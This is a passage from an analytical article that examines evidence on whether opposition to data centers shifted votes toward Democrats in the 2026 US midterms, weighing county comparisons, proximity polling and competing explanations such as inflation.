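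The example also shows that the memo's figures are only loosely consistent. Losing 154 votes would reduce the Republican margin in that county from 40 points to about 39.5, a much smaller change than the 2.1-point gap. Most of the gap would have to come from Democratic gains too small or too uneven to be statistically significant, or from differences between the counties that the memo adjusted for in the vote totals but not in the raw gap.

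County totals also do not show which voters changed their behavior. Some Republicans may have switched to the Democrats while a similar number of Democrats stayed home, leaving the Democratic total unchanged.

### Other reasons those counties might have moved

Chance is unlikely to explain the consistency across states. If each state were equally likely to lean either way, at least 14 of 16 would show the pattern only about once in 500 tries. But some other characteristic could both attract data centers and move votes. Developers look for much the same things in every state, including power lines, fiber-optic cable and access to a city, so the same confounding could occur in all 16.

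Counties with those features are often on the edge of a growing metropolitan area. Their voters may be younger and better educated than those in other counties that Trump won easily, and both characteristics affected the vote in 2026. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), voters aged 18 to 29 backed Democrats by 72 to 25 percent, while those 65 and older narrowly backed Republicans. High school graduates without further education backed Republicans by 54 to 43 percent. Fox News does not list age, education or income among the characteristics that Humans First adjusted for. Adjusting for past voting and recent trends would capture part of the effect of these characteristics, but not a new shift among younger or college-educated voters in 2026.

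The adjusted gap for proposed projects is the smallest of the figures but the most useful, because it compares more similar places and covers counties where the dispute was probably still going on.

Humans First campaigns against data centers and wants Republican politicians to fear supporting them, so it had a reason to look for a penalty. The group identified 114 large projects proposed in 92 strongly Republican counties, which indicates where the next fights may happen and also serves as a warning to the officials who represent those counties. But the group cautions in its memo that the results show association, not causation, and it reports the lack of Democratic gains, which makes the penalty less alarming. Other researchers could repeat the work because it uses public returns. They could find out fairly quickly how much of the gap remains by adding education and income and checking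 whether the same counties also moved toward Democrats in 2018.

### What the gap could mean in Ohio

Few candidates attacked an opponent over data centers as heavily as Sherrod Brown attacked Jon Husted, so Ohio's Senate race is a good test of how large any effect on votes was. Brown's lead grew during the count. With 99 percent of the expected vote reported, he had 2,301,042 votes to Husted's 2,077,748, according to ABC News, a lead of 223,294 votes, or about 5 points, out of roughly 4.6 million.

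The table is based on the assumptions that data centers caused the whole gap Humans First found and that the gap is measured in the margin between the parties. The shares of the vote cast in affected counties are illustrative.

| Assumption | Votes added to Brown's lead | Share of his lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points in counties with a fifth of Ohio's voters | About 10,000 | 5% |
| 2.2 points in counties with half of Ohio's voters | About 51,000 | 23% |
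| 2.2 points in every county | About 101,000 | 45% |

Even the most generous assumption explains less than half of Brown's lead. If the 2.2 points refer to the Democratic vote share rather than the margin, the last figure doubles to about 202,000, still less than his lead.

Humans First compared counties with each other, so its calculation could not detect an effect that was equally strong everywhere. Brown's ads reached the whole state, and the rise in wholesale power costs affected customers far from any data center. If 112,000 people spread evenly across Ohio, or 2.4 percent of its voters, switched from Husted to Brown because of data centers, they would account for Brown's entire lead, and the county comparison would not detect them. The figures therefore make it unlikely that anger near data centers decided the race, but they can't rule out a statewide effect.

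A much smaller effect could decide a closer race. On the morning after the election, only dozens of votes separated the Senate candidates in Mississippi. Almost any issue could have decided a race that close, so the narrow margin is no particular reason to attribute the result to data centers.

### Polling of people who live near a data center

On October 15, The Economist published an analysis comparing poll respondents' locations with those of data centers. As quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers*, it found that people within 2 kilometers of a data center site were about six percentage points more likely to support Democrats than people farther away. There had been no such difference six months earlier.

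Together with the earlier result, this is stronger evidence than a single comparison. If people near data centers had always been more Democratic, the difference would have shown up in the spring. Something must have changed between April and October, when data centers became a major campaign issue.

Other changes in those months could have had the same effect. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas. If city residents turned against Trump faster than others did over the summer, people near data centers would have too. The estimate is also probably imprecise, because few respondents in a typical national poll live within 2 kilometers of a site. With 500 such respondents, for example, the margin of error for their Democratic support alone would exceed 4 points.

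Pew also found in April that living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views of data centers. This is consistent with The Economist's result for the spring, but Annenberg found much the same in the early summer, when opposition was already rising quickly. If proximity did change votes by October, the most likely reason is that people near a data center gave the issue more weight, not that they disliked data centers more than others did.

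The Economist's six points and the Humans First gap also measure different effects. In a county where 5 percent of voters lived within 2 kilometers of a site, a six-point rise among them would add only 0.3 points to the Democratic share and at most 0.6 points to the margin. For the county-wide gap to reach 2.2 points, many people living farther away would also have to change their votes.

### The argument over whether the backlash helped Democrats

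Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers were related. They suggest that Republicans' connections with an unpopular AI industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses, a more cautious claim than the headline. Their main evidence is their August poll, in which 65 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents cited environmental harm and 15 percent cited quality of life.

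Opposition to data centers could plausibly have moved votes toward Democrats, since Trump was the industry's most prominent defender. A post-election survey of battleground voters by Hart Research supports this. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that voters said by 56 to 20 percent that Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue, whereas neither party had an advantage in August. Voters blamed data centers more than any other factor for making energy prices worse.

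But Climate Power, which released the survey, wants Democrats to require clean energy for data centers and so benefits if people believe the issue wins elections. The 21 points may also partly reflect how people voted, since someone who decides to vote Democratic because of inflation will often say that Democrats are better on other issues too. The Massachusetts researchers' poll is limited because it measured opposition in August rather than votes in November.

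Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that concerns about data centers "probably didn't actually flip many votes", but accepts that one could call the issue instrumental because Democrats used it so often in attack ads. The Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staffers, counted 136 federal and governor's races with paid messages about holding technology companies accountable. These races included 74 percent of the House seats that the Democratic campaign committee hoped to flip.

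The number of ads about data centers shows that campaigns thought the issue would win votes, but it doesn't measure how many votes the issue won. Democrats would otherwise have spent the money on another attack, perhaps on grocery prices or corruption, which voters ranked above data centers. The issue gained them votes only to the extent that ads about it worked better than those other ads would have.

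Some evidence suggests that the issue did not move votes. Reason cites an analysis of advertising and results in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. It also reports that operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that the message was performing poorly. Reason supports data centers but argues that the issue hurt Republicans. It responds to this evidence by saying that so many candidates had turned against data centers that Democrats struggled to stand out.

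A simpler explanation for the advertising result is that campaigns spend the most in close races, while Democrats in safe seats have little need for attack ads. Democrats who ran data center ads would therefore have smaller margins on average even if the ads helped them. A fair test would compare candidates in equally competitive districts.

Individual races do not clearly show whether the issue moved votes either. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff 2026) cites a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign that data centers played a role. But Democrats won in many unexpected places that year, and some of those districts were bound to have a data center dispute. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both courted the industry, then turned against it as the election approached. Abbott, a Republican, lost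 and Shapiro, a Democrat, won, as one would expect if party mattered much more than either man's record on data centers.

Other explanations for the national result have stronger support. CBS News (2026) found that most voters called inflation a hardship, and that people who thought the economy was bad or their own finances had worsened voted for Democrats. PBS News reported that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Most voters appeared exhausted by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

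Electricity bills are part of the cost of living, so data centers probably contributed to the economic discontent. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at a Newsweek panel on November 10 that voters were not angry about one specific thing but felt that the world was moving faster and was less in their control, Mills reported. If he is right, it may be impossible to separate the votes that data centers moved from those that prices moved.

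The size of the Democratic victory limits how much a small effect could have changed. Aronoff reported that Democrats had won at least 259 House seats by November 6, 41 more than they needed for a majority. They had also won 54 Senate seats, so Republicans would have had to win four more races to keep control. Brown's 5-point lead was one of the smaller ones. With some votes still uncounted, Democrats led by about 8 points in Maine, 12 in Texas and 18 in Georgia, all far more than the 2.2 points that Humans First found in counties with large data centers.
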